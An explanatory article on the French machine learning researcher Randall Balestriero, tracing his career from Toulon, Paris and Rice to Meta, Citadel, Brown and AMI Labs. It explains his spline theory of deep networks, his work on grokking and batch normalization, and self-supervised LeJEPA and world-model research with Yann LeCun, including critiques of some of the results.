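# Randall Balestriero: career and research, from spline theory at Rice to world models at Brown

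## Who is Randall Balestriero, and how did he come to Brown?

Randall Balestriero is a French machine learning researcher who has been an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University since summer 2024. During his doctorate at Rice University, he developed a mathematical account of deep networks as splines, which are functions made of simple pieces joined together. His other main line of work, begun in 2021 with the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, is on networks that learn from unlabelled data.

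A deep network is a function built from many layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of numbers A, adds constants b, and then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The multiplication and addition form an affine map, Ax + b, whose graph in one dimension is a straight line. Without the nonlinear step, two layers in a row would compute A₂(A₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to a single affine map, so a hundred layers could do no more than one. Training adjusts the entries of the A's and b's, often many millions of them, until the network's outputs fit the data.

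Before producing its output, a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is usually much shorter than the input. Good embeddings of two photographs of the same dog are close together even if almost none of the pixels match. A network can learn such embeddings from examples that people have labelled "dog" or "cat", but labelling is slow and expensive. Self-supervised learning instead creates a training task from the data itself. For instance, a researcher can take two crops of one photograph and train the network to predict the embedding of one crop from the embedding of the other. A small predictor can then be trained on the embeddings with far fewer labels.

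### Toulon and Paris

Balestriero studied for his bachelor's degree in applied mathematics, economics and computer science at Toulon University from 2011 to 2014, according to his CV. Undergraduates there had few openings for research. According to Brown CS News' *Randall Balestriero Joins Brown CS As Assistant Professor*, he found one through Hervé Glotin, who taught him graph theory and was using AI to pick out whales and dolphins in underwater recordings. This work led to several of his earliest publications, including conference papers with Marie Trone and Glotin on the clicks of the Amazon river dolphin. For one of these papers, the team recorded at 1 MHz, or a million samples a second, over twenty times the rate of a music CD.

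He then spent 2014 to 2016 in Paris, at Pierre et Marie Curie University and the École normale supérieure, on a master's degree with Francis Bach on the "Optimization of Decision Trees via Differentiable Partitions". A decision tree sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no questions (is this reading above 5?). Each question cuts the space of possible inputs in two, until the input lands in a cell that has its own prediction. Because the cuts are abrupt, a small change to a threshold either changes nothing or moves an example to the other side. The usual method of training, which follows the slope of the error downhill, therefore has no slope to follow. Making the partition differentiable means softening the cuts to create a slope. He returned to the idea in a 2017 preprint, *Neural Decision Trees*. This work may anticipate the later spline theory, which also divides the input space into regions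 with a simple rule in each, though he doesn't connect the two in his short biography.

### Wavelets, earthquakes and Mars

In that biography, Balestriero writes that he has worked on "learnable signal processing" since 2013, starting with wavelets. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation. To analyse a recording, you slide stretched and squeezed copies of the wavelet along it and measure how well each copy matches at each moment, which shows what frequencies are present and when. Traditionally, an engineer picks the wavelet's shape in advance. In Balestriero's version, a few adjustable parameters describe the shape, and training tunes them along with the rest of the network. In a 2019 paper with Glotin, he did this for animal chirps using cubic splines, which are curves made of joined cubic pieces. He has therefore used splines to define filters as well as to describe whole networks.

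Seismologists, like people who listen for whales, work with long continuous recordings that are mostly noise and have few labels. In 2020 Balestriero, Baraniuk (his doctoral supervisor) and a group of geophysicists that included Léonard Seydoux, Maarten de Hoop and Michel Campillo published a method in *Nature Communications* for clustering earthquake signals and background noises without labels. Their network groups similar stretches of a recording without needing a catalogue of known earthquakes, though someone still has to work out what each group is. In 2021 he also co-wrote work on slow slip events, in which a fault moves too gradually to cause an ordinary earthquake, and on forecasting volcanic eruptions.

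Balestriero's CV lists a 2021 paper, *Anatomy of Continuous Mars SEIS and Pressure Data From Unsupervised Learning*, which uses data from InSight, a stationary NASA lander whose seismometer was called SEIS. His biography describes this work as an application "in the NASA's Mars rover for marsquake detection", but InSight was not a rover, and the paper's title indicates an analysis of recordings rather than software aboard the spacecraft. De Hoop co-wrote *Unearthing InSights into Mars* (2023), which cites the 2021 paper, and he and Balestriero both co-wrote *Multi-scale clustering and source separation of InSight mission seismic data* (2023).

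### Rice, Meta and Citadel

Balestriero moved to Houston in 2016 for a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Rice under Richard Baraniuk, and finished in 2021 with a thesis on "A spline theory of Deep Learning". Baraniuk co-authored most of his papers from those years. Fellow students Romain Cosentino and Zichao Wang worked with him on the geometry of neural networks and on recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence step by step), and Behnaam Aazhang, a Rice professor, co-authored several of the papers with Cosentino. Balestriero later co-advised Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun, and by about 2022 the two had published three conference papers together.

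In 2021 he joined LeCun as a postdoctoral researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, in New York. His project was titled "Bridging the gap between practices and theories in AI". There he began studying self-supervised learning and the side effects of standard training tricks such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. In 2022 he had four papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, all with LeCun. He also advised two doctoral students, Polina Kirichenko and Quentin Garrido, during their internships at FAIR.

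Balestriero then moved from Meta to finance. According to an organization-chart site, The Org's *Randall Balestriero*, he worked at Meta from June 2021 to March 2023, then at Citadel, the American hedge fund, as a quantitative researcher until April 2024. He lists his unit there as GQS (Global Quantitative Strategies) and describes the work as prediction and representation learning on "highly noisy" financial time series that are also nonstationary, meaning their patterns change over time. Before he joined Citadel, his CV already listed second place in a contest to predict stock market volume, run by another hedge fund, CFM.

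*Towards Financial World Modeling*, a study he co-advised after he had left, shows how bad nonstationarity can be. Merchant, Guthrie and colleagues (2026) varied the random seed of a training run and the month on which they tested the model. The month accounted for 97.2% of the variation in how well the model predicted returns, and for even more when it predicted changes in volatility or in the gap between buying and selling prices. Somebody who tested on one good month could easily think the model predicted well in general. Balestriero credits his time in industry with "driving my research agenda" towards practical solutions.

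### Why a university

Balestriero joined Brown in the summer of 2024, in July according to The Org, as one of four new hires in a large expansion of the computer science department. He told Brown CS News that he chose a university because it let him publish ("If you can't publish, it kills the point") and collaborate with anyone, which he sees as the way to stay up to date. The article goes from Meta to Brown without mentioning Citadel, so whether he had the hedge fund in mind is a guess. It would make sense, since trading firms have good reason to keep successful methods secret.

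In the same interview he said he does not bother with a theorem that "won't answer at least one question for a practitioner". He complained that real networks are very hard to prove anything about, so deep learning theorists usually remove whatever gets in the way until a proof works, and by then the proof is no longer about the networks people use.

An aside at the top of his CV gives the practical motive: "we can not cross-validate everything". Cross-validating means training a model under many different settings and keeping whichever version does best on data held back from training. Ten settings with five options each give nearly ten million combinations, and even one run of a large network can be expensive. A theorem that fixes one of the settings in advance reduces the search. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), for example, presents a self-supervised method that uses a proof to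 determine how the embeddings should spread out, leaving a single trade-off to tune.

The rule concerns the purpose of a theorem and does not guarantee that its assumptions are realistic. Some of Balestriero's own assumptions are strong. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove their central result for worlds whose hidden variables are independent and follow a bell curve. They address this partly by testing the method on natural images and in other cases where the assumptions may fail.

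His teaching follows his research fairly closely. His Brown University faculty page lists a research seminar on self-supervised learning for fall 2025 and the department's deep learning course for spring 2026. He told Brown CS News that when he supervises students, he tries to stay involved in every part of a project, from the experiments to the writing, because he does not want to discuss their work without understanding every detail.

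### Meta, AMI Labs and his current co-authors

He has also had a second affiliation since then. The Org, an organization-chart site, lists him as returning to FAIR as a visiting researcher in April 2025. The site is thin evidence on its own, but *LeJEPA*, from November 2025, lists both Brown and Meta-FAIR as his affiliations, so only the starting month depends on The Org.

LeCun was leaving Meta at about that time. That December, less than a month after LeCun announced his departure, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that LeCun was in talks to raise money for a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. AMI Labs says it is building world models, which predict how a situation will change, usually in response to an action, so that a machine can plan.

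Balestriero's papers show that he followed, at least in part. In the spring of 2026 he still listed only Brown, both on the paper with Klindt and on *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). By August, *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) gave his affiliation as "Brown University, AMI Labs". In October, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) again listed him under both, with LeCun and Balestriero as equal advisers. The finance study of the same month lists only Brown, which suggests that he uses the company's name for work done with the company.

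That establishes a research affiliation with AMI Labs by August 2026, but the kind of post he holds is unclear. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), a newsletter that follows the company, said in October that several papers identified him as an AMI researcher although he had not announced being hired. In June, the company's site named seven people, including LeCun and Michael Rabbat, another *H-JEPA* author, but not Balestriero. None of these five 2026 papers lists Meta as an affiliation.

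Balestriero's most regular recent co-author is LeCun. David Klindt, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, works with Balestriero on theory, particularly the question of when a network recovers the true hidden variables behind its data. Many of the first authors are junior researchers at other institutions, such as Lucas Maes at Mila in Montreal and Yilun Kuang and Wancong Zhang at New York University. Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago co-advised the finance study with Balestriero; its first author, Humzah Merchant, is at Brown. Leyang Hu wrote *Curvature Tuning*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, with Balestriero and Matteo Gamba. The paper, listed in ML Anthology's *Balestriero, Randall*, is about steering a trained network through a single parameter. Balestriero has also worked with Wenquan Lu and Hai Huang on a subject further from his usual research, training language models on mathematical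 reasoning, in a 2026 preprint listed in dblp's *Randall Balestriero*.

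## What is the spline view of deep networks that he developed at Rice?

When Balestriero started his doctorate in 2016, engineers could train a network to recognize photographs, but they had no useful description of the function it computed. The code lists the steps (multiply, add, replace negatives with zero, repeat), but it is hard to see from them how the output depends on the input. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) rewrote that function as a spline, a kind of function that mathematicians already knew how to analyse. A shorter version appeared at the ICML conference the same year and a journal version in 2021, the year of his thesis.

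Other researchers had already noticed that many networks consist of affine pieces. Guido Montúfar and colleagues had counted the pieces in 2014, and others had linked particular kinds of network to splines. Balestriero and Baraniuk added one explicit formula that covers most of the architectures then in use.

### The largest of several affine functions

Their building block is the max-affine spline operator, or MASO. It turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into several outputs. Output k is

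max over r of (a_kr · x + b_kr)

Here a_kr is a list of slopes, b_kr is a constant, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add the results". Each output therefore has several affine functions and takes the largest of their values at x.

The ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in these networks, replaces a number u with max(0, u). This is a MASO with two candidates, one with slope 0 and one with slope 1, both with constant 0. If an affine step comes first, the unit computes max(0, w · x + b), whose candidates are 0 and w · x + b. The absolute value, max(−u, u), is also a MASO, and so is max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values in an image.

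With an ordinary spline, someone has to choose where the pieces join, and optimizing the joins and pieces together is very hard, especially in many dimensions. In a MASO, the joins lie wherever two candidates tie for largest, so training only has to adjust the slopes and constants, and the joins move with them.

### One affine map per region

For an input x, each unit in the first layer outputs the largest of its candidates. If x moves a little without changing which candidates are largest, the layer computes A₁x + b₁, where A₁ and b₁ collect the slopes and constants of those candidates. The second layer does the same to the result, and composing two affine maps gives another affine map. Repeating this through the last layer gives the main result, that the whole network is a single affine map, Ax + b, for all inputs that share the same largest candidates. These inputs make up a region. Crossing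 into the next region changes A and b, but the output does not jump, because the old and new largest candidates are equal at the border.

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to see this. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1).

| Input | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) | A | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x | 1 | 0 |
| above 1 | x | x − 1 | 2 − x | −1 | 2 |

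At x = 0.5 the units output 0.5 and 0, so f is 0.5. At x = 3 they output 3 and 2, so f is 3 − 4 = −1, which equals 2 − x.

The graph rises to a peak at 1 and then falls. A maximum of affine functions can't do that, because its slope never decreases from left to right. So a network built from MASOs is not always a MASO itself. Here, the negative weight, −2, causes the slope to decrease. The network is still an affine spline, which is enough for the main result.

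Two on-off units allow four combinations, but only three occur here, since no x is both above 1 and below 0. A layer of D ReLU units can produce up to 2^D regions. For a thousand units, that limit has more than 300 digits, so nobody can list all the regions of a realistic network. But a single region is easy to work with, because running the network on an input identifies the region that contains it, and backpropagation, the standard method for computing slopes in a network, then gives A.

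With more than one input, each first-layer unit divides the input space along a flat sheet, or hyperplane. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes how sheets from later layers fold each time they cross a sheet from an earlier one. In a network that sorts images into two classes, the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is a single sheet from the last layer, folded many times.

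### Templates

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Inside a region, the score for a class is one row of A multiplied by the input, plus a constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk read that row as a template, an image-sized pattern that the network matches against the input. The entries of the row are also the slopes of the score with respect to each pixel. Researchers were already plotting these slopes as "saliency maps" to see which parts of an image mattered to a network. For a piecewise affine network, the map describes the function exactly throughout the region.

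The templates leave out the constant, which also changes from region to region. Balestriero and Baraniuk tested how much this matters on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained without constants or batch normalization (a standard rescaling step) classified 76.0% of the test images correctly from its templates alone. A network trained with both reached 80.6%, but its accuracy fell to 34.6% when the constant was dropped from its predictions. The more accurate network's templates alone were therefore a poor guide to its decisions.

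In the same paper, Balestriero and Baraniuk used templates to describe memorization. They proved that an idealized network with enough capacity and a limit on template size would use a scaled copy of each training image as the template for the correct class and negative copies as the templates for all other classes. As a remedy, they added a training penalty that pushes the rows of the final layer towards right angles with each other. The penalty improved test accuracy on CIFAR10 and the hundred-class CIFAR100 without changing the architecture.

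### The regions as a power diagram

Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues described the shape of the regions in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) using a power diagram, a variation on the Voronoi diagram. A Voronoi diagram divides a map among, say, post offices by assigning every point to the nearest one. In a power diagram, each centre μ also has a number ρ, and a point x is assigned to the centre with the smallest ‖x − μ‖² − ρ, where ‖x − μ‖ is the distance from x to μ. A centre with a larger ρ can therefore be assigned points that are closer to another centre.

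The connection with MASOs takes one line of algebra:

‖x − a‖² − (‖a‖² + 2b) = ‖x‖² − 2(a · x + b)

Since ‖x‖² is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the largest a · x + b also has the smallest left-hand side. The slopes a are therefore the centres, or "centroids", and ‖a‖² + 2b is the head start, which the paper calls the radius. A single ReLU has centroids 0 and 1, with radii 0 and 1 respectively. The border between its two regions is where x² = (x − 1)² − 1, which gives x = 0, the point where the ReLU changes slope.

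For a layer, each region's centroid is the sum of the slopes the units select there, and each further layer subdivides the existing regions with new power diagrams. Locating a point in an arbitrary power diagram with 2^D cells could take 2^D comparisons, but a layer of D ReLU units makes only D separate two-way choices, so a network can use many regions with little computation.

In the 2019 experiments, Balestriero and colleagues never found more than one image in the same region of a standard network, from the start of training to the end. This makes it hard to take literally the comparison in *Mad Max* between regions and clusters of similar inputs. If a network treats two photographs of a dog alike, it must be because their separate regions have similar maps.

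*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reuses these centroids to study features, the properties of an input that a network has learned to detect. The paper gives formulas for a region's centroid and radius that do not require computing any other region. A centroid can lie outside its own region, so it is not a typical member of it.

### Drawing the regions

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) limits the number of regions it has to draw by covering only a flat slice of the input space, such as the plane through three training images. On this slice, the first layer's borders are straight lines. SplineCam finds where they cross and traces the polygons between them. It then uses each polygon's affine map to find where the next layer's borders fall on the slice and cut the polygon into smaller ones. It repeats this for every layer.

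The drawing is exact except for rounding error, but it can be slow to compute. Finding 1,000 regions took about seven minutes for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The method also lets a researcher generate inputs that lie exactly on a decision boundary. When Humayun and colleagues did this for a small digit classifier, some of the images on its boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, a sign that the boundary was in the wrong place. Each drawing shows only one plane, a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions, and another plane might look different.

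### What does training find?

The results so far hold for any weights, including random ones. *Mad Max* proves that two MASO layers, if the first is wide enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. Knowing that a network is a spline therefore rules out almost nothing about what it will learn. The same network can fit correct labels or randomly shuffled ones, and it is an affine spline either way. Explaining learning requires working out which spline training produces and why. Balestriero and colleagues list this as an important open problem in their 2024 overview.

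The theory does help explain how training proceeds. Balestriero and Baraniuk had already applied it to batch normalization. For each unit, this technique subtracts the average of the unit's values over the current batch of training examples and divides by their standard deviation. Engineers had used it since 2015 because it sped up training and improved results, and the usual explanation was that it smoothed the error surface that training descends. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, objected that it also helps networks whose error surfaces are already smooth.

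They explain batch normalization by its effect on the borders. If a unit subtracts μ from w · x, its border is where w · x = μ, and the squared distance from an example to that border is (w · x − μ)²/‖w‖². The sum of these squared distances over all examples is smallest when μ is the average of w · x, which is what batch normalization subtracts. Batch normalization therefore moves each border as close to the data as possible, even before training begins and without labels. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves that layer's own borders where they are but changes how the borders of later layers fold.

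To test whether the starting position matters, Balestriero and Baraniuk computed the averages and standard deviations once, froze them, and then trained a large image classifier as usual. It learned faster and became more accurate than one that started from ordinary random weights. They also argued that the borders jitter because every batch has a slightly different average, and that this forces the network to leave a wider margin between the training examples and its decision boundary. Consistent with this argument, adding about 15% to the variance of the jitter raised accuracy slightly, from 93.34% to 93.68% on CIFAR10 and from 72.22% to 72.74% on CIFAR100.

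### Grokking

Grokking occurs when a network begins to generalize or becomes robust long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers first reported it in 2022 in small networks learning modular arithmetic, and it seemed to be a curiosity. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) suspected that grokking was common but was often not visible in accuracy on ordinary test images. They therefore also tracked accuracy on adversarial inputs, which are test examples altered slightly to make the network fail.

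They wanted to relate this to the density of regions around the data. Counting regions directly takes too much computation, so they counted borders. Around each data point they placed a frame, usually with 50 corners, made by taking one step forwards and one step back along each of 25 random perpendicular directions. If a unit is on at some corners and off at others, its border passes through the frame. They then sent the corners through to the next layer and counted again. They called the result "local complexity" and averaged it over a thousand or more points. They kept the frames small because later layers distort large ones, which makes the count less reliable.

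The networks included a small one trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, several image classifiers, and a 12-layer GPT-style model that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's text. Robustness began to appear after about 10,000 training steps in both the digit network and ResNet18, a classifier trained on CIFAR10. By 200,000 steps, ResNet18 was almost as accurate on adversarial images as on ordinary ones.

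Local complexity usually dipped at first, rose while the network was fitting the data, and then fell again. The second fall always came before the late improvement. SplineCam drawings of the digit network showed the borders moving away from the training images and gathering near the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this "region migration" and propose that it explains grokking. Once few borders remain near an image, the network is close to a single affine map over a wider area around it. If the slope there is also gentle, a small change to the image barely changes the output. The abrupt changes happen between the classes, where the classifier's output has to change. In a similar experiment, reported in the 2024 overview, the number of regions in one slice halved when training continued for about 37 times longer after the network had fitted its data.

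The "always" in the title goes too far. The main experiments left out batch normalization, and when Humayun and colleagues added it to their CIFAR10 networks, late robustness either failed to appear or came much later. The 2022 analysis offers a reason: batch normalization pulls borders towards the data, and in grokking they have to move away. But that analysis also describes batch normalization as nearly universal in high-performing networks, so the exception covers a lot of ordinary practice, at least for image classifiers. (Language models generally do without it.)

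Humayun and colleagues say they do not know why the borders migrate so late. The order of events makes migration a plausible cause of robustness. A better test, which the overview suggests as future work, would be to penalize local complexity during training and see whether robustness arrives sooner. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* took up the subject in December 2024.

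### Smooth networks and curvature tuning

Many current networks, including most language models, use smooth functions instead of the ReLU. These functions bend gradually, so there is no region on which the network is exactly affine. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2019) addresses this by making the choice between candidates a matter of degree. A ReLU chooses the larger of two candidates, 0 and x. The soft version multiplies x by a weight of σ(βx/(1 − β)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and β is between 0 and 1. As β approaches 1, the weight approaches either 0 or 1, and the function becomes the ReLU. At β = 0.5, it is x · σ(x), a smooth function already in use under the name Swish.

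This puts smooth and piecewise affine networks in one family, but the exact regions are lost because both candidates now contribute everywhere. Humayun and colleagues still found similar rises and falls in local complexity in networks with a smooth activation function, so some of the spline view holds in practice. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to describe this way because their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, which an affine map cannot do. The 2024 overview states that its analysis does not fully cover transformers, although it applies to networks that they use as components.

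Balestriero has since used the geometry of networks to detect toxic text and to monitor world models. He has also used the "soft" version of the theory to adjust a network after training. Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, take a trained network, leave its weights alone, and replace every ReLU with

½ x σ(βx/(1 − β)) + ½ (1 − β) log(1 + e^(x/(1 − β)))

The first half of the formula is the soft choice from 2019, which gives slightly lower outputs than the ReLU, and the second half smooths the maximum itself, which gives slightly higher ones. Hu and Balestriero average the two because either error would build up over many layers. Lowering β from 1 makes the decision boundary bend more gently. Hu and Balestriero write that the network becomes entirely linear at β = 0, but that does not follow from their formula, because its second half is then ½ log(1 + e^x), which is still a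 curve. This doesn't affect their experiments, which only tried values from 0.5 upwards.

To tune the network, Hu and Balestriero then try about fifty values of β and keep the best, with no further training. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, this raised ResNet18's accuracy by a relative 2.57% when they transferred it across seventeen image datasets, and its accuracy on adversarial images by a relative 11.76%. However, they chose β using the same test images on which they reported the results, so these figures probably overstate the improvement.

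## What has he worked on with Yann LeCun, and what is his group doing now?

With LeCun, Balestriero has worked mainly on what to train a network to do when its data has no labels. The spline theory describes a network after that choice has been made. Two theoretical papers from his Meta years came before LeJEPA, the method that much of his group's current research builds on.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), written with LeCun and Jérôme Pesenti, then Meta's head of AI, challenged the common belief that deep networks work by interpolating between their training examples. The paper counts a new input as interpolation only if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every example. For data spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the number of examples has to exceed about 2^(d/2)/d before a new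 one has much chance of landing inside. At d = 100 that is about 11 trillion, and even a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. By this definition, a network that recognizes new photographs is nearly always extrapolating. But the definition is too narrow to explain much about generalization. For example, if the training points lie around a circle, a new point on the circle between two of them is outside the hull, but most people would still say that guessing its value from its neighbours is interpolation. Balestriero and his coauthors also concluded that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will generalize.

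In *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods* (2022), he and LeCun showed that leading self-supervised methods amount to classical spectral methods, which place data points on a map using the eigenvectors of a table of similarities. In self-supervised learning, the table records which inputs are views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph. VICReg corresponds to Laplacian eigenmaps, which keep neighbours close together. SimCLR corresponds to multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between all points as closely as possible, and Barlow Twins to canonical correlation analysis, which finds what two sets of measurements have in common. The researcher's choice of which inputs to pair therefore strongly affects what a network learns.

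### Why a JEPA can collapse

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which extends the task of predicting one crop's embedding from another's to views of any kind. Since a JEPA doesn't have to reproduce pixels, it can ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But the easiest way to make embeddings predictable is to give every input the same one, which makes the prediction error zero and the embeddings useless. This is called collapse. In a milder form, the embeddings vary along only a few of their dimensions.

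Earlier methods used tricks to prevent collapse. Many train a network to match a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of itself, and block the training signal from passing through the teacher. This often works, but it has little theoretical justification and the extra settings need careful tuning. In LeJEPA, Balestriero and LeCun replaced these tricks with a penalty on any departure from the distribution that their proof supports.

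### Why a Gaussian?

The embeddings have to be useful for tasks that nobody has specified yet. The standard way to test them is a linear probe, a linear predictor trained on frozen embeddings. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions with variances λ₁ and λ₂, which add up to 2. If the labels are noisy, the probe's weights change from one training sample to the next, and their total variance is proportional to 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂. With equal variances, this sum is 2. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, it is 10.5, because the probe must estimate one of its weights from a direction in which the data barely vary. Equal variances always give the smallest sum.

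Unequal variances can also cause bias. A probe often has a penalty of some strength p on large weights, which multiplies each weight by λ/(λ + p), where λ is the variance in that weight's direction. If p is 1, equal variances of 1 leave every weight at half its proper size. Variances of 1.9 and 0.1 leave the weight in the wide direction at 66% and the one in the narrow direction at 9%, so a task that depends on the wide direction would benefit. Balestriero and LeCun therefore prove only that there is always some task for which unequal variances are worse. Equal variances are the safe choice when the later tasks are unknown, though someone who knows the tasks may be able to do better.

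So far any isotropic distribution would do, meaning one with equal spread in every direction. The argument for a Gaussian comes from predictors that average the labels of nearby points. Where the density of points slopes, more of the neighbours lie on the denser side and pull the average towards them. For a given total variance, the Gaussian has the least slope on average and therefore the least bias of this kind. (For one of the two predictors they study, the proof concerns an upper bound on the bias.)

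### SIGReg and the LeJEPA loss

It is hard to test directly whether points in hundreds of dimensions follow a Gaussian distribution. SIGReg, the penalty in LeJEPA, instead tests one-dimensional projections, because two distributions are identical if their projections onto every direction are identical. At each training step it picks random directions, about a thousand by default, and projects the embeddings onto each, which gives one number x per example and direction. For each direction, it then averages e^(itx) over the examples at 17 values of t and compares each average with e^(−t²/2), the value for a standard bell curve. If the network has collapsed and every x is 0, the average is 1 for every t. At t = 2 the bell curve's value is only 0.14, so the penalty is large.

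A simpler penalty like VICReg's, which checks only means, variances and correlations, can miss distributions that aren't Gaussian. For example, an X-shaped cloud of points can have a perfect bell curve along both axes and no correlation between them, yet be far from Gaussian along other directions. Balestriero and LeCun hid such an X in two of 512 dimensions. With only 16 random directions per step, SIGReg detected the X and reshaped it into a Gaussian. Drawing 16 new directions at every step works better than using thousands of fixed ones.

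The full loss is

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg

For images, the prediction error compares the embeddings of eight crops of each photograph, two large and six small, with the average embedding of the two large ones. The only trade-off weight is λ, and its recommended value is 0.05. Users still have to choose the learning rate and other ordinary training settings.

### How good are the embeddings?

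A large vision transformer (ViT-H/14) trained without labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, reached 79% accuracy with a linear probe. The method also worked without changes on about 50 smaller architectures, which all scored between 91.5% and 95% on a ten-class subset. The training loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with later accuracy, or nearly 99% after a correction for λ, so a researcher can compare training runs without labels.

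Balestriero and LeCun write that LeJEPA consistently beats I-JEPA, an earlier method from Meta, on other image datasets, but their table shows a more mixed result. With all the labels available, LeJEPA's ViT-L averages 79.5% over eight datasets, against 78.5% for I-JEPA and 80.7% for an improved I-JEPA. The better argument for LeJEPA is efficiency, since this network had half as many parameters as the I-JEPA ones and trained for a third as many passes through the data.

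They also trained small LeJEPA networks from scratch on Galaxy10, which has 11,000 galaxy images in ten classes, and compared them with DINOv2 and DINOv3, Meta's leading image models, which had learned from huge collections of natural images. With one labelled galaxy per class, the better LeJEPA network scored 31.1%, slightly above DINOv3's 30.2%. The other LeJEPA network scored 28.7%, and DINOv2 scored 27.7%. They report a substantial lead for LeJEPA with more labels. The results are encouraging for scientists who have small collections of unusual images, but they don't show that LeJEPA's loss is better than DINO's, because the comparison didn't include a DINO model trained on the galaxies.

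### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, applies the same penalty to videos of actions. An encoder turns each frame into an embedding of 192 numbers, and a predictor uses the most recent embeddings and an action to predict the next embedding. Maes and colleagues trained both parts together on recorded episodes, without rewards or task descriptions.

To plan, the system embeds the current frame and a picture of the goal. It generates random sequences of actions, predicts where each leads, keeps those that end closest to the goal's embedding, and generates new sequences similar to them. After several rounds, it carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, then plans again from a new frame.

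LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It makes a full plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a rival model. DINO-WM uses frozen DINOv2 embeddings and needs about 200 times as many vectors to represent a frame. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube in 3D. It has one loss weight to tune, compared with six for PLDM, an earlier model whose paper Balestriero and LeCun co-wrote.

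Its weakest result came on the easiest task, Two-Room, in which a dot must pass through a door to reach a point in another room. It reached about 87% of the goals, while competing methods reached 97% or more. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg is the cause, because the dot's position can be described with just two numbers and is hard to spread over a 192-dimensional Gaussian.

Singh (2026), an independent researcher, investigated this anomaly in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel from the paper and code and trained it four times for about six dollars a run. The best version reached 47 of 50 goals (94%), compared with 42 (84%) for the model that Maes and colleagues released. That difference could be due to chance, and every figure comes from a single random seed. Singh also counted 18 million parameters, not 15 million, and had to correct four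 details of the data processing that the released settings files leave out.

More importantly, the released settings place the goal 25 frames ahead and allow 50 steps, but the paper's appendix lists 100 frames and 150 steps. With the appendix's numbers, the released model reached only 14% of the goals. Singh also found that a model's accuracy at predicting one step ahead did not indicate how well it would reach distant goals. Of the three models compared, the one with the least accurate predictions reached 80%, by far the most.

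Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, give mathematical reasons why one-step accuracy can mislead. Their September paper is aimed at LeNEPA, a method for time series that uses LeJEPA's penalty, and they tested simple synthetic processes rather than LeWorldModel. In one process, each value is 0.9 times the previous value, plus random noise. A predictor learned the 0.9 almost exactly, but its average squared error was 1.0 after one step and 5.1 after sixteen. The training is hardly at fault, because the noise is unpredictable and even the true formula does no better.

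In their other, more worrying example, a point moves round a circle and the predictor receives only one of its coordinates. The current value alone doesn't determine where on the circle the point is, so the error after sixteen steps is 0.778. Given the last eight values, the predictor's error falls to 0.056. A penalty on the distribution of the embeddings can't supply the missing information. In a third test, Wang and colleagues increased the weight of a simplified penalty a hundredfold and the error stayed about the same. LeWorldModel is partly protected because it uses several past frames and replans often, but it still predicts a single next embedding, so it can't represent several possible futures.

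### Does the model learn the right variables?

A planner also needs embeddings that contain the right information. Klindt and colleagues model the world as a list of hidden variables z, such as positions and velocities, which an unknown process scrambles into images. They assume that the variables are independent and Gaussian, and that from one view to the next they change to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

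where ρ is between 0 and 1. They prove that a network with the lowest possible LeJEPA loss recovers z exactly, up to a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits each coordinate of the embedding into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, as functions of z. Between two views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, the correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any curvature makes one view harder to predict from the other, so the best embedding is purely linear. Since a rotation preserves distances, a planner that minimizes distance to the goal will find the same plan in the embeddings as in the true variables. Klindt and colleagues also prove that among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

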